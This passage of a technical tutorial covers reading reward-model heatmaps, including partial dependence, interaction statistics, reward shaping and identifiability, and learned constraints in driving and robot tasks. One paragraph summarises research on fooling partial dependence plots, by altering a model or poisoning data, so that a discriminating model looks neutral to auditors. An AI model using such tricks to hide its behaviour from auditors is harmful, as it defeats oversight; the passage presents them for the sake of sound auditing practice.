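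The method needs four predictions per record, however fine the grid is. Partial dependence on a 50 by 50 grid needs 625 times as many. But each average uses only the records in one interval or cell, so a cell without records has no average. Heiß and colleagues found the method particularly sensitive to small samples.

The two methods can disagree even if the model is perfectly accurate everywhere. Apley considers the function $x_1 x_2$ for two normally distributed inputs with correlation $\rho$. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is zero, while the accumulated local effect is $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$, a U-shaped curve if $\rho$ is positive. Apley says it is unclear which is more meaningful, and advises against interpreting one input alone when it interacts strongly with another.

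### The H-statistic

The four-legged robot from the previous section has 253 pairs of inputs, so it helps to know which pairs interact before drawing any maps. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed a number for this, now known as Friedman's H-statistic:

$$H_{12}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[\text{PD}(x_{1,i}, x_{2,i}) - \text{PD}_1(x_{1,i}) - \text{PD}_2(x_{2,i})\right]^2}{\sum_i \text{PD}(x_{1,i}, x_{2,i})^2}$$

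Here $\text{PD}_1$ and $\text{PD}_2$ are the partial dependences on each input alone, and all three functions have their means subtracted. The statistic measures the share of the variation in the two-input map that the two one-input curves do not reproduce. It is 0 if the two inputs do not interact.

Suppose the dataset consists of four dry-road records, one for each entry in the table above. The mean reward is −0.75. After we subtract it, the sum of the two curves differs from every entry by 1.25, and $H^2$ is $4 \times 1.25^2 / 17.2 = 0.36$. So about a third of the variation comes from the interaction.

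Friedman and Popescu also define a version for one input against all the others together, which helps in choosing reference values. If it is zero for an input that isn't on the axes, changing that input's reference value shifts the whole map by a constant, so any value will do. For the road input it would be well above zero, which suggests that one map is not enough.

The statistic can mislead, however. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) tested it on a standard simulated benchmark with one true interaction. The statistic did not detect the interaction and was highest for two pairs of inputs that have no effect on the outcome. If neither input matters, the denominator is close to zero, and a little noise in the model produces a large ratio. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) found that most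 of the false interactions on this benchmark disappeared without the division.

It is also hard to tell whether a value is large. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that the statistic can exceed 1 and that there are no guidelines for calling an interaction strong or weak. Friedman and Popescu suggest repeatedly retraining the model on artificial data without interactions to see what values arise by chance. This takes a lot of compute for a large reward model, so the statistic is more useful for deciding which maps to draw than as evidence in itself.

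### Inputs that cannot vary separately

Slices and partial dependence both change some inputs without adjusting the others, which is a problem if the inputs are correlated. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that partial dependence may then use input combinations that are unlikely or physically implausible.

Unlikely combinations can still be important. Driving at 30 m/s on a wet road may be almost absent from the records, but it can happen. Anyone checking a reward model for a vehicle would want to know what it predicts there, even though the prediction may be poor because the network had few examples.

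Averaging makes no sense for inputs that are tied by definition. A reward model for an insulin pump might take as inputs the latest dose and the "insulin on board", the amount still active in the body from all recent doses, including the latest. Right after a dose, the insulin on board can't be smaller than that dose. If both axes run from 0 to 10 units, half the map shows impossible states, such as a dose of 8 units with 3 units on board. A better map plots the latest dose against the insulin that was active before it, and adds the two in each cell to get the insulin on board.

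Angles cause the same problem. Many robots' states represent an angle by its sine and cosine, which avoids a jump between 359° and 0°. The squares of the two must add up to 1. If the cosine stays at 0.8, the sine can only be 0.6 or −0.6, so a map that varies the sine from −1 to 1 consists almost entirely of impossible states. Partial dependence on the sine repeats this error because it varies the sine while keeping each record's cosine fixed. Putting the angle itself on the axis and computing both inputs from it solves the problem.

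Accumulated local effects reduce the problem but don't remove it. If a record has a sine of 0.6 and a cosine of 0.8, moving the sine to 0.65 makes the squares add up to 1.06 instead of 1. That state is also impossible, but it is close to a real one, so the network's prediction is more likely to be sensible.

| Plot | Where it evaluates the model | Impossible inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Slice heatmap | Every cell, with one set of reference values | Yes, where they don't fit the cell |
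| Partial dependence | Every cell, with every record's other inputs | Yes, often many |
| Individual curves | The same points, shown separately | Yes, but a dot can mark the recorded value |
| Conditional average | Recorded states | No |
| Accumulated local effects | Recorded states, moved to the edges of their interval or cell | Yes, but only slightly off |

The H-statistic has the same weakness as the partial dependence it uses, as *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes.

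In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how much dependence between inputs matters in practice. They summed a model's one-input curves and checked how well the sum reproduced the model's predictions on new data. They prove that partial dependence gives the best possible sum if the inputs are independent, and that this no longer holds if they are dependent. On real datasets with dependent inputs, the best curves came from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs. They did not test two-input maps.

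Unrealistic combinations also make deception possible. Xin and colleagues showed that altering a model's predictions for such combinations can make its partial dependence plots look neutral, while the model still discriminates in nearly all real cases. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, had already manipulated the plots by changing the data instead of the model. An auditor who receives a reward model from a developer with something to hide should therefore not rely on partial dependence alone. Predictions for recorded states are a useful check, because Xin and colleagues' method leaves most of them unchanged.

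### When to fix, when to average and when to show many slices

Fixing the other inputs is best for a question about a specific situation, such as what the model predicts on a wet road. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) plots a reward learned from intensive-care records against blood oxygen "for an otherwise healthy patient". As oxygen drops below average, the reward for ventilating the patient becomes much higher. The plot is easy to understand, but most real patients with very low oxygen probably have other abnormal measurements too, so the low-oxygen end of the curve may describe a kind of patient who is very rare.

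Averaging is appropriate if the other inputs only raise or lower the reward by the same amount across the whole map, or if the goal is to find the average itself, such as the expected reward over a known mix of roads. The caption should name the dataset used for averaging, since a different one can change the map. A histogram of how often each plotted value occurs also helps, and *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes one beside each partial dependence plot.

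In all other cases it is safer to show several slices. To check whether they are necessary, one can draw a second heatmap of the standard deviation across records in each cell, much as Goldstein and colleagues plot the standard deviation of their curves' slopes. With 20% wet roads, the vehicle's second map would be 0 in the outer bands and 2 in the middle one, where the average is misleading. Two slices, one dry and one wet, then show the whole reward function. If friction varied continuously, slices at a low, a middle and a high value from the records would be a reasonable start.

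## Which parts of the pictured shape the training data determine

Two reward functions can fit the training data equally well but produce different heatmaps. Which one a network learns then depends on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights, so the differences between their heatmaps mean little. Two reward functions can also produce different heatmaps but have the same optimal policies, so an ideal agent would behave the same way under both. Training data can fail to determine features of the reward that affect the agent's behaviour, while determining others that don't.

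### Adding a constant

If the colour scale runs from the lowest prediction to the highest, adding 2 to every reward changes only the numbers beside the colour bar. The change also can't be detected from comparisons between clips of equal length, since both totals rise by the same amount.

The constant can still change what the agent does if the agent can influence how long an episode (one run of the task) lasts. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, where the optimal policy is to take the shortest path. If we add 2, each step earns +1 and the optimal policy is to avoid the goal forever. The two heatmaps have identical colours, and both rewards fit equal-length comparisons equally well. In their experiments with tasks that end at a goal, the standard method performed "catastrophically poorly" unless they corrected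 for this.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) describe one correction in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They treat a finished episode as continuing forever in its final state with a reward fixed at 0, and they include such steps in the clips. For example, one clip might have five real steps, and another might have three real steps and two steps after the end. Adding a constant of 2 to the reward for each real step raises the first clip's total by 10 and the second's by 6, so the comparison contains evidence about the constant.

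If a task can end early, it matters whether the rewards on a map are above or below zero, so the caption should explain how training fixed the constant added to every reward. When the training data are numerical scores, they determine this constant, because the loss compares each prediction directly with a score.

### Multiplying by a positive number

Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The heatmap also looks the same if its colour scale is fitted to its own values, but its contrast doubles if it shares a scale with another model's map.

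Comparisons do provide evidence about scale, through how consistently people answer. If two clips have total rewards of 5 and 3, doubling every reward raises the predicted share of people who choose the first clip from 88% to 98%. Two groups who care equally about a task can therefore produce maps with different contrast because one group makes fewer mistakes. If people never contradict themselves, larger rewards always fit the answers better, so the scale depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large rewards.

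Perfectly consistent answers can also leave the distances between rewards undetermined. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is the better choice if the prize is 11, when it earns 0.5 on average, but not if the prize is 9, when it earns −0.5. In both cases, someone who always prefers the clip with the higher reward ranks the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss third. A map learned from such answers would have its colours in the right order, but the distances between them, which determine the better action here, could be wrong.

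Occasional mistakes in the comparisons supply the missing information if they are more common when two clips are close in reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparisons with such mistakes determine more about the reward than comparisons without mistakes do.

### Potential shaping

A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current one:

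$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the extra terms over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds the potential of the state it leads to, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so only the first and last terms remain. The last term disappears because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, and the potential of the final state must be zero if it does. The return therefore changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no policy can influence because it depends only on the starting state.

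Now apply this to the vehicle approaching an obstacle. Let each step last one second, so that the distance $d$ falls by $v$, and let the discount factor be 0.99 and the potential $0.1d$. As long as $d$ is larger than $v$, shaping adds

$$0.99 \times 0.1(d - v) - 0.1d = -0.001d - 0.099v$$

The original reward rose by 0.033 for each extra metre per second. The shaped reward falls by 0.066. On a dry road, some of the values are:

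| Speed and distance | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 100 m | 0.33 | −0.76 |
| 20 m/s, 100 m | 0.67 | −1.41 |
| 30 m/s, 100 m | 1.00 | −2.07 |
| 20 m/s, 25 m | −4.33 | −6.34 |

At 100 m, the fastest of the three speeds used to have the brightest colour and now has the darkest. A viewer would conclude that the learned reward encourages slow driving, although the optimal policy hasn't changed. The sudden drop of 5 at the braking distance stays in the same place because the added term changes smoothly.

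A vehicle that starts 100 m away loses exactly 10 from its return, however it drives. At 20 m/s it loses about 2 on each of five steps, and at 10 m/s it loses about 1 on each of ten steps. If it stays parked at 100 m, it loses 0.1 per step forever, which also adds up to 10 after discounting.

When $d$ is no larger than $v$, the vehicle reaches the obstacle during the step and the episode ends. The final potential must be zero, so shaping adds $-0.1d$. This potential needs no adjustment to meet that condition, because it is zero at a distance of zero.

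A potential of −100 in every state, including the final one, violates the condition. Shaping then adds a constant $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$ to every step, so longer episodes gain more. If the final potential is 0 instead, the last step gains 100 and every earlier step gains 1, so the discounted total gain is 100 for any length of episode.

Potential shaping can also move an edge. If the potential of each state is the vehicle's own reward there, the current reward cancels, leaving 0.99 times the reward of the next state. On a dry-road map that assumes the vehicle keeps its speed, the drop at 20 m/s moves from 29 m to 49 m, because a vehicle at 49 m will be at 29 m one step later. Below 20 m, where the next step ends the episode, the reward becomes 0. The states closest to the obstacle therefore look harmless and the dark band lies further out, but the optimal policy is the same.

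### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward cannot be detected even with unlimited data. The last column below adds how each change affects a heatmap.

| Data | What stays open | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| The set of best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Almost any colours are possible |
| Choices by a demonstrator who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among possible next states | Slopes can reverse and edges can move |
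| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and the reward of unreachable transitions | Slopes can reverse and edges can move |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | The reward of impossible transitions | Nothing changes in possible cells |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | The same, plus the scale and sometimes more | The order of the colours stays, but the steepness may change |

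It matters whether a map comes from demonstrations or comparisons, because demonstrations can't distinguish the vehicle's original reward from the shaped one, but comparisons of short clips can. For two one-step clips at 100 m, one at 10 m/s and one at 20 m/s, people should choose the faster clip 58% of the time under the original reward and 34% under the shaped reward. Comparisons of whole episodes from the same start can't reveal the difference, because shaping changes both returns by the same amount.

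In the second row, how the reward is divided among next states matters only if the next state is partly random. Suppose a vehicle that drives onto ice skids half the time. One reward gives −2 for a skid and 0 otherwise, and another gives −1 either way. Both average −1, so the demonstrator behaves the same under either. A heatmap plotted for the no-skid outcome shows 0 for the first reward and −1 for the second.

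This difference matters if someone uses the reward in a new environment. If skids become 90% likely, the averages become −1.8 and −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics change, dividing the reward differently in the old environment can produce any average reward in the new one. Potential shaping is safer in this respect, since the earlier proof about shaping doesn't depend on the dynamics.

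Holding the next state at one reference value fills a map with impossible transitions, and even unlimited data leave those colours completely open.

The results are a best case because they assume a finite number of states, unlimited data and people whose choices follow the assumed formula exactly. The favourable fourth row also relies on comparisons between clips of different lengths, including a single step against an empty clip. Real comparisons usually involve clips of equal length, which leave at least the constant undetermined.

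### Plotting a simpler equivalent reward

Since many rewards are equivalent, one can choose the most readable of them and plot that. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, do this in five steps:

1. Take a learned reward $r$. The method only needs its predictions, so any kind of model will do.
2. Decide which rewards count as equivalent. They allow every reward that potential shaping can produce from $r$, and they leave the scale alone.
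3. Choose a cost that is low for readable rewards.
4. Represent the potential by a table or a small neural network, and adjust it by gradient descent until the shaped reward $r'$ has the lowest cost it can find.
5. Plot $r'$ instead of $r$.

They try two kinds of cost:

$$J_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|r'_t|\,\right] \qquad J_{\text{smooth}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|r'_t - r'_{t+1}|\,\right]$$

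The sparsity cost favours rewards that are close to zero on most transitions, so a viewer can concentrate on the exceptions. The smoothness cost favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. They also test versions of these costs that replace $|x|$ with $\log(1+|x|)$, which penalises a few large values less. Because a reward can be readable in more than one way, they suggest plotting the result for each cost.

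Jenner and Gleave's main tests use a 10 by 10 grid. Each cell of the plot contains a circle for staying put and four triangles for the moves to neighbouring cells, so the plot shows every action and none has to be held constant. In one task, the reward is 1 at a goal in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere, and in the other it encourages the agent to follow a diagonal path. Jenner and Gleave disguised both rewards with potentials, including the distance to the goal and random numbers, and their method recovered rewards close to the originals.

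This shows that the optimisation works, but the method was likely to succeed here because it removed exactly the kind of change that they had added. Learned rewards are a harder test. When they trained models on simulated comparisons in the same grids, the processed maps still looked very noisy, though the goal tended to be somewhat more visible. Models trained on demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning were even further from the true reward.

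The method did better on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. Because the task has infinitely many transitions, Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during successful drives instead of drawing a heatmap. The processed curves were noisy but much simpler than the originals, especially when the simulated comparisons came from a shaped reward. They argue that the remaining noise probably reflects errors in the learned reward, since the method produced clean curves from disguised versions of the true reward. If they are right, a map that still looks messy after processing may indicate that the reward was learned poorly.

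However, a simple map may not be the one people had in mind. For the vehicle, a potential of about $0.0337d$ cancels the benefit of speed wherever the next step doesn't reach the obstacle, leaving only the penalty of 5 and a tiny penalty of $0.0003d$ per step. The absolute reward, averaged evenly over the dry map, falls from about 1.0 to 0.7, so this version has a lower sparsity cost than the original. The braking curve would stand out against an almost uniform background, but the viewer would see no benefit from speed, because that benefit now takes the form of a small penalty for every second the vehicle remains far away.

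Jenner and Gleave also point out that potential shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. An agent trained on the original reward may therefore learn a different policy from the one a reader would expect from the processed map.

#### EPIC's canonical form

Gleave and colleagues dealt with equivalent rewards in another way in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They wanted to measure how different two rewards are without counting potential shaping or scale as a difference. Their measure, EPIC, first converts each reward to a canonical form. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for a transition that starts in state $x$, with the action and the next state drawn at random, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. The canonical form is then

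$$C_r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left[m(s') - \bar m\right]$$

If we add potential shaping to $r$, its effects on the four terms cancel, so rewards that differ only by such shaping have the same canonical form. EPIC then measures the correlation between two canonical forms, which does not depend on their scale.

One could plot the canonical form, but it wasn't designed to be readable. Because the vehicle's reward depends only on the current state, its canonical form is 0.99 times the next state's reward, minus a constant. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the drop would again be at 49 m instead of 29 m. The random draws also combine states that can't follow one another, and the model's predictions for those combinations may be arbitrary. Jenner and Gleave note that EPIC can compare learned rewards with one another, but can't show whether any is correct without a true reward.

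### If people judge by regret

The results on comparisons assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox et al. (2023) show that if people judge by regret instead, the same training procedure learns a different function.

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage is

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

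where $V^*(s)$ is the value of the state under an optimal policy. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. The formula for regret-based choices is therefore the Bradley–Terry formula with $A^*$ in place of the reward. A network that trains on such choices will approximate $A^*$, even if the people who train it call the output a reward.

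Shaping the original reward with the potential $\Phi = V^*$ and then averaging over next states also gives the advantage, so an agent that uses the advantage as its reward has the same optimal policies as under the original reward. Knox and colleagues suggest this may explain why the usual method works so well in practice despite its doubtful assumption about people.

A heatmap of the advantage, by contrast, shows how much worse the assumed action is than the best one in each cell, not whether the state itself is good. Suppose the vehicle can no longer stop in time, and braking hard is the best it can do. On a reward map, this state has a penalty of 5, but on an advantage map for hard braking it has a value of 0, the same as a safe state in which braking hard is also best. The advantage map for "keep the same speed" would be dark there, as it would be for any other state in which keeping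 the same speed is a serious mistake.

One way to check whether the model has learned an advantage is to plot its highest prediction over all actions in each state. If it has, the map should be almost the same colour everywhere. The check isn't conclusive, because some ordinary rewards, such as −1 for every step, also produce a map like this.

A learned advantage is never exact, and the errors can change the agent's behaviour. Knox and colleagues traced this to loops, which are sequences of steps that return to their starting state. If the predicted advantages around some loop add up to more than zero, an agent without discounting can repeat it forever and never finish the task. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will end the episode, even if the task calls for it to continue.

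They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds with simulated regret-based choices. In each run they used the learned function both as a reward for further training and directly, by taking the action with the highest prediction. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the loops correctly predicted which use would do better. The researchers don't yet know what determines whether the loops in a learned function come out positive or negative. Including steps after the end of the episode brought the highest prediction in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

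Loop sums also help in comparing two heatmaps. Without discounting, potential shaping can't change a loop sum, because the loop starts and ends at the same potential. If two models give clearly different sums for the same loop, shaping alone can't explain the difference between their heatmaps.

Instructions and training can also change how people judge clips. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people judge by either summed reward or regret. Showing people the summed reward or regret of each clip worked well, and so did training them beforehand. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others. In a follow-up, people who had learned one of the two rules failed to apply it in a new task, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. Two teams could therefore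 get different kinds of map from comparisons of the same clips because they gave different instructions, so the instructions belong in the caption or the methods section.

### A check against known goals

In simulations, researchers know the true goal and can test whether a heatmap shows it. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) did this in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, using Maze2D, a set of tasks in which an agent steers a ball through a maze. They generated paths through the maze with a diffusion model, a network that generates data by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

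For each of four mazes, Nuti and colleagues trained a base diffusion model on paths between random points. They then trained eight expert models, each on paths to one fixed goal. At every stage of noise removal, the base model and an expert push a path in slightly different directions. Nuti and colleagues trained a reward network so that its gradient, the direction in which its output rises fastest, matched this difference. If both diffusion models were perfect, this would determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect where the maximum is.

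Each cell of the map shows the average reward predicted for the short pieces of path in the base dataset that passed through it. The map is therefore closer to a conditional average than to a slice, since other inputs, such as the ball's velocity, take whatever values they had in the data. The start and goal positions were also spread evenly over the maze to make the maps easy to interpret.

Eight goals in each of four mazes, with five training runs per goal, gave 160 maps. After slight smoothing, the maximum was within one cell of the true goal in 125 of them (78.12%, with a margin of 6.40 percentage points). Results were about the same in the two simpler mazes as in the two harder ones. In a smaller test with 10,000 recorded transitions instead of 10 million, the figure was 75%.

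That is far better than a random peak would do in a large maze, but the brightest spot was in the wrong place in about one map in five. The margin of error is probably too small, because it treats the 160 maps as independent even though they involve only 32 different goals.

The test also covers only the location of the maximum. A map can peak at the goal and still slope the wrong way elsewhere. Nuti and colleagues partly addressed this by training new agents on the extracted rewards. These agents earned about 74% as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward, while random behaviour earned close to nothing. The extracted rewards must therefore have given useful guidance in much of the maze, but we can't tell from this result which parts of each map were right.

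## How constraints show up in a reward heatmap

A constraint is a limit that behaviour must respect, such as a minimum distance from the car in front. A reward model can learn a constraint from feedback or demonstrations even if nobody wrote it down. On a heatmap, the constraint usually appears as an edge. The reader then has to find out whether the edge is in the right place and whether a constraint produced it.

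### Typical shapes

The clearest sign of a constraint is a sharp drop in reward along a line or curve. A line parallel to one axis suggests a limit on one input, such as a speed limit. A slanted or curved edge suggests a rule that involves both inputs, such as one based on the invented vehicle's braking distance.

The region beyond the edge often has a low, nearly constant reward. The vehicle receives the same penalty of 5 whether it would stop one metre too late or fifty. Within its dark region, the reward changes only with speed, and it rises as speed increases because it still includes $v/30$. An agent that maximised only its next reward would therefore accelerate.

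A narrow band of high reward can appear where the task rewards the agent for moving towards a limit. In one task from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent balances a pole on a cart. The reward is 0.1 per step at positions of 0 or more and 1 per step at −0.01 or less, but a constraint forbids positions of −0.015 or less. The allowed positions with the highest reward therefore form a strip 0.005 wide. If a map covered positions from −1 to 1 with 100 cells, each cell would be four times as wide as the strip, and the band might not appear.

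Real edges can have less regular shapes. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., 2022) plots a cost function learned from about 1,000 recorded lane changes on German highways. The function scores constraint violation instead of task success, and the plot's axes are the car's sideways velocity and its signed distance from the target lane. The cost is high in the two opposite quadrants where the car moves away from the lane. Separate limits on distance and velocity could not describe this constraint, because a car 10 m from the lane has to move towards it at about 1 m/s or more, while a car 2.5 m away may move in either direction.

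### Testing an edge against a rule

An edge that looks plausible may still be wrong by a dangerous amount. One can test it in four steps:

1. Write down the expected rule before looking at the map. For the vehicle it is $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$.
2. Extract the contour. In each speed column, find the distance at which the prediction is halfway between its levels on the two sides of the edge. At 20 m/s on a dry road these levels are −4.33 and 0.67, so the contour is where the prediction crosses −1.83.
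3. Subtract the rule's distance from the contour's distance in every column. Ignore offsets smaller than a cell.
4. Repeat with other reference values, including some that should move the contour and some that should not.

How the offset changes with speed can help identify its cause. The table shows the offsets that three different errors would produce on the dry map.

| Speed | Rule | Extra margin of 5 m | Extra reaction time of 0.5 s | Friction of 0.6 instead of 0.7 |
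|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 7.3 m | +5 m | +5 m | +1.2 m |
| 20 m/s | 29.2 m | +5 m | +10 m | +4.9 m |
| 30 m/s | 65.6 m | +5 m | +15 m | +10.9 m |

Someone who checked only 20 m/s could not tell the fixed margin from the friction error. An offset that grows in proportion to speed is also ambiguous. The potential shaping that moved the drop outwards by 20 m at 20 m/s looks like a one-second reaction time, but it doesn't change the optimal policy.

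The fourth step can show that the network has learned only part of a rule. Suppose the contour matches the rule on the dry map but, at 20 m/s, stays at 29 m when the road is wet. The offset at that speed is then −29 m, and the network has learned a braking distance that ignores friction.

Gaurav and colleagues ran a similar test with a cost function for following other cars. They learned it from about 100 trajectories in HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. The network's only inputs were the car's speed and the distance from its centre to the centre of the car in front, so their map shows the whole function and there are no reference values to vary.

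Dividing the distance to the edge by the speed gives a time gap. The edge was at 60 to 80 m at 20 m/s and at 125 to 150 m near 40 m/s, a gap of 3 to 4 seconds in both cases. Two comparison methods put it at 160 to 180 m at the higher speed. A roughly constant time gap is a sensible rule, but this gap is well above the commonly recommended two seconds, which would put the edge at 40 m at the lower speed and 80 m at the higher. Measuring from centre to centre adds about a car's length, which explains only a small part of the difference.

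Nobody knows the rule these drivers followed, so the map can be plausible without being accurate. It is also an average over five training runs. If each run had a sharp edge in a slightly different place, the average would show a gradual one, so the width of the transition may reflect differences in where the runs place the edge.

### A drop is a price, not a prohibition

An agent that maximises reward will accept a penalty if it gains more elsewhere. Suppose that violating the braking rule once incurs a penalty of 5 but lets the vehicle drive at 30 m/s instead of 15 m/s for the next 11 steps. Each of those steps earns 1.0 instead of 0.5, for a total gain of 5.5, or 5.2 with a discount factor of 0.99, so breaking the rule is optimal. With only ten later steps, the discounted gain would be 4.7, and the vehicle would do better to obey.

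A gain of 0.5 per step that lasted forever would be worth

$$0.5 \times \frac{0.99}{1 - 0.99} = 49.5$$

so a penalty above 49.5 would deter this violation no matter how long the benefit lasted. Without discounting or a time limit, no finite penalty would be enough. The same drop on a heatmap can therefore be an effective deterrent in one task and a minor expense in another. To tell which, one needs to know the discount factor, the length of an episode and how much the agent could gain by crossing the edge.

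Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two things apart. The agent maximises its reward subject to a limit on a separate cost:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \beta$$

If each violation has a cost of 1, there is no discounting and the limit $\beta$ is 0.1, the agent may average at most one violation per ten episodes, however much reward more violations would bring. Gaurav and colleagues call this a soft constraint because a single episode may break it, whereas a hard constraint must hold in every episode.

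### Learning the cost separately

Inverse constraint learning assumes the reward is known and infers the cost function from demonstrations. If the reward were also unknown, it would be hard to tell whether a driver keeps a distance because of a rule or because the driver likes having space.

The method of Gaurav and colleagues alternates between two steps. It trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can within the current cost limit, then adjusts the cost function to reduce the loss

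$$L(c) = -J_{\text{agent}}(c) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; J_{\text{expert}}(c) - \beta\right)$$

where $J$ is the average total cost of a set of trajectories and $\lambda$ is 15. The cost rises where the agent goes, unless this would push the experts over their limit. After several rounds, it should be high in the places that a reward-seeking agent would visit and the experts avoided. The theoretical version of this procedure provably ends with the experts' behaviour under some assumptions, but the practical version has no such guarantee.

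The true constraint is known in all four synthetic tasks. Two are 7 by 7 grids with forbidden cells. In the other two, an agent balances a pole on a cart. One requires the cart to stay at positions of 0.2 or more, and the other forbids the agent from pushing right at positions of 1 or more, or left at −1 or less. The table gives the mean squared error between the learned and true costs, which both lie between 0 and 1. GAIL-Constraint adapts a method for imitating experts, and ICRL is an earlier method for hard constraints.

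| Task | GAIL-Constraint | ICRL | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Cart stays right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Cart returns to the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

A uniformly grey map, with a cost of 0.5 everywhere, would have an error of 0.25. Gaurav and colleagues judge that GAIL-Constraint found the correct constraint in every task but the last, though more diffusely. A map can apparently show a recognisable pattern and still have a larger error than a uniformly grey one.

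Like Cliff Walking, the last task needs one map per action. A map averaged over left and right would show a medium cost at both ends of the track, although the rule allows the cart to be there as long as it pushes back towards the middle.

The limit $\beta$ also affects the colours. It was 0.99 in the grids, so a single visit to a cell with a cost of 1 would exceed it. When Gaurav and colleagues raised it to 2.99 and 5.99, more cells received a high cost, because the experts could pass through some high-cost cells without exceeding their limit. A caption for a cost map should therefore state $\beta$.

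An accurate cost function doesn't guarantee accurate behaviour. In a simulated running task, the method's cost function had an error of 0.05, compared with 0.35 for ICRL, but the agents trained with ICRL were closer to the experts in how often they visited each place. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that a better algorithm for training the agent could close this gap.

#### The constraint-inference benchmark

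*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides tasks in which the demonstrators are trained agents that obey a known rule. For example, three simulated walking robots must stay at positions of −3 or more. The paper shows the learned cost in a one-variable partial dependence plot over position, so a reader can check whether the cost rises at −3. One variable is enough because the rule involves only one input, but for a rule like the vehicle's, averaging over speed would turn the edge into a slope.

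The histogram beside each plot counts the positions that the newly trained agent visited during tests. An empty part of the histogram means that this agent stayed away from those positions, but the cost function may still have had training examples there.

VICRL, the method behind these plots, learns a distribution over possible constraints instead of a single one. Agents trained with it broke the true rule in 0%, 2% and 7% of test runs with the three walking robots, but in 39% with the pole and 59% with a swimming robot. Other methods did better on some tasks, and no method was best on all.

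The benchmark also includes four 7 by 7 grids that let readers compare whole maps. Most of the methods produced agents that behaved much like the demonstrators, but the learned constraints differed clearly from the true ones and were usually too large. Extra forbidden cells don't affect behaviour if they are off the agent's route, but they would matter if someone reused the cost function with a different goal.

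### Missing data and early endings

Demonstrators who obey a rule leave no data on the forbidden side of it, so the edge of a constraint often coincides with the edge of the data. A rule is a good explanation for the edge if the demonstrators all stopped there even though more reward was available beyond it. If they had nothing to gain by going further, the missing data is not evidence of a rule, and the colours beyond the edge depend on how the network extrapolates.

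The driving maps probably contain an example. The two comparison methods gave a high cost to some very large gaps, although a rule against following too closely should penalize only small ones. Gaurav and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a step that explicitly keeps the cost of the experts' states low.

Better coverage can improve the map. In one of the grids, Gaurav and colleagues made agents slip in a random direction on some moves. The error fell from 0.08 with no slipping to 0.02 with slipping on 10% of moves. They attribute the drop to the agents visiting more cells. At 50%, the error was back to 0.08 because the demonstrations had become too noisy.

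A simple way to check whether the data support an edge is to plot the training states over the heatmap, for both the demonstrators and any agents that took part in training. Retraining the network from different random starting weights also helps, because an edge that the data support should stay in place, while an extrapolated one will often move. Staying in place is weaker evidence than moving, since networks of the same design may extrapolate in similar ways. The most direct check is to get feedback on a few states beyond the edge, in a simulator if they are dangerous.

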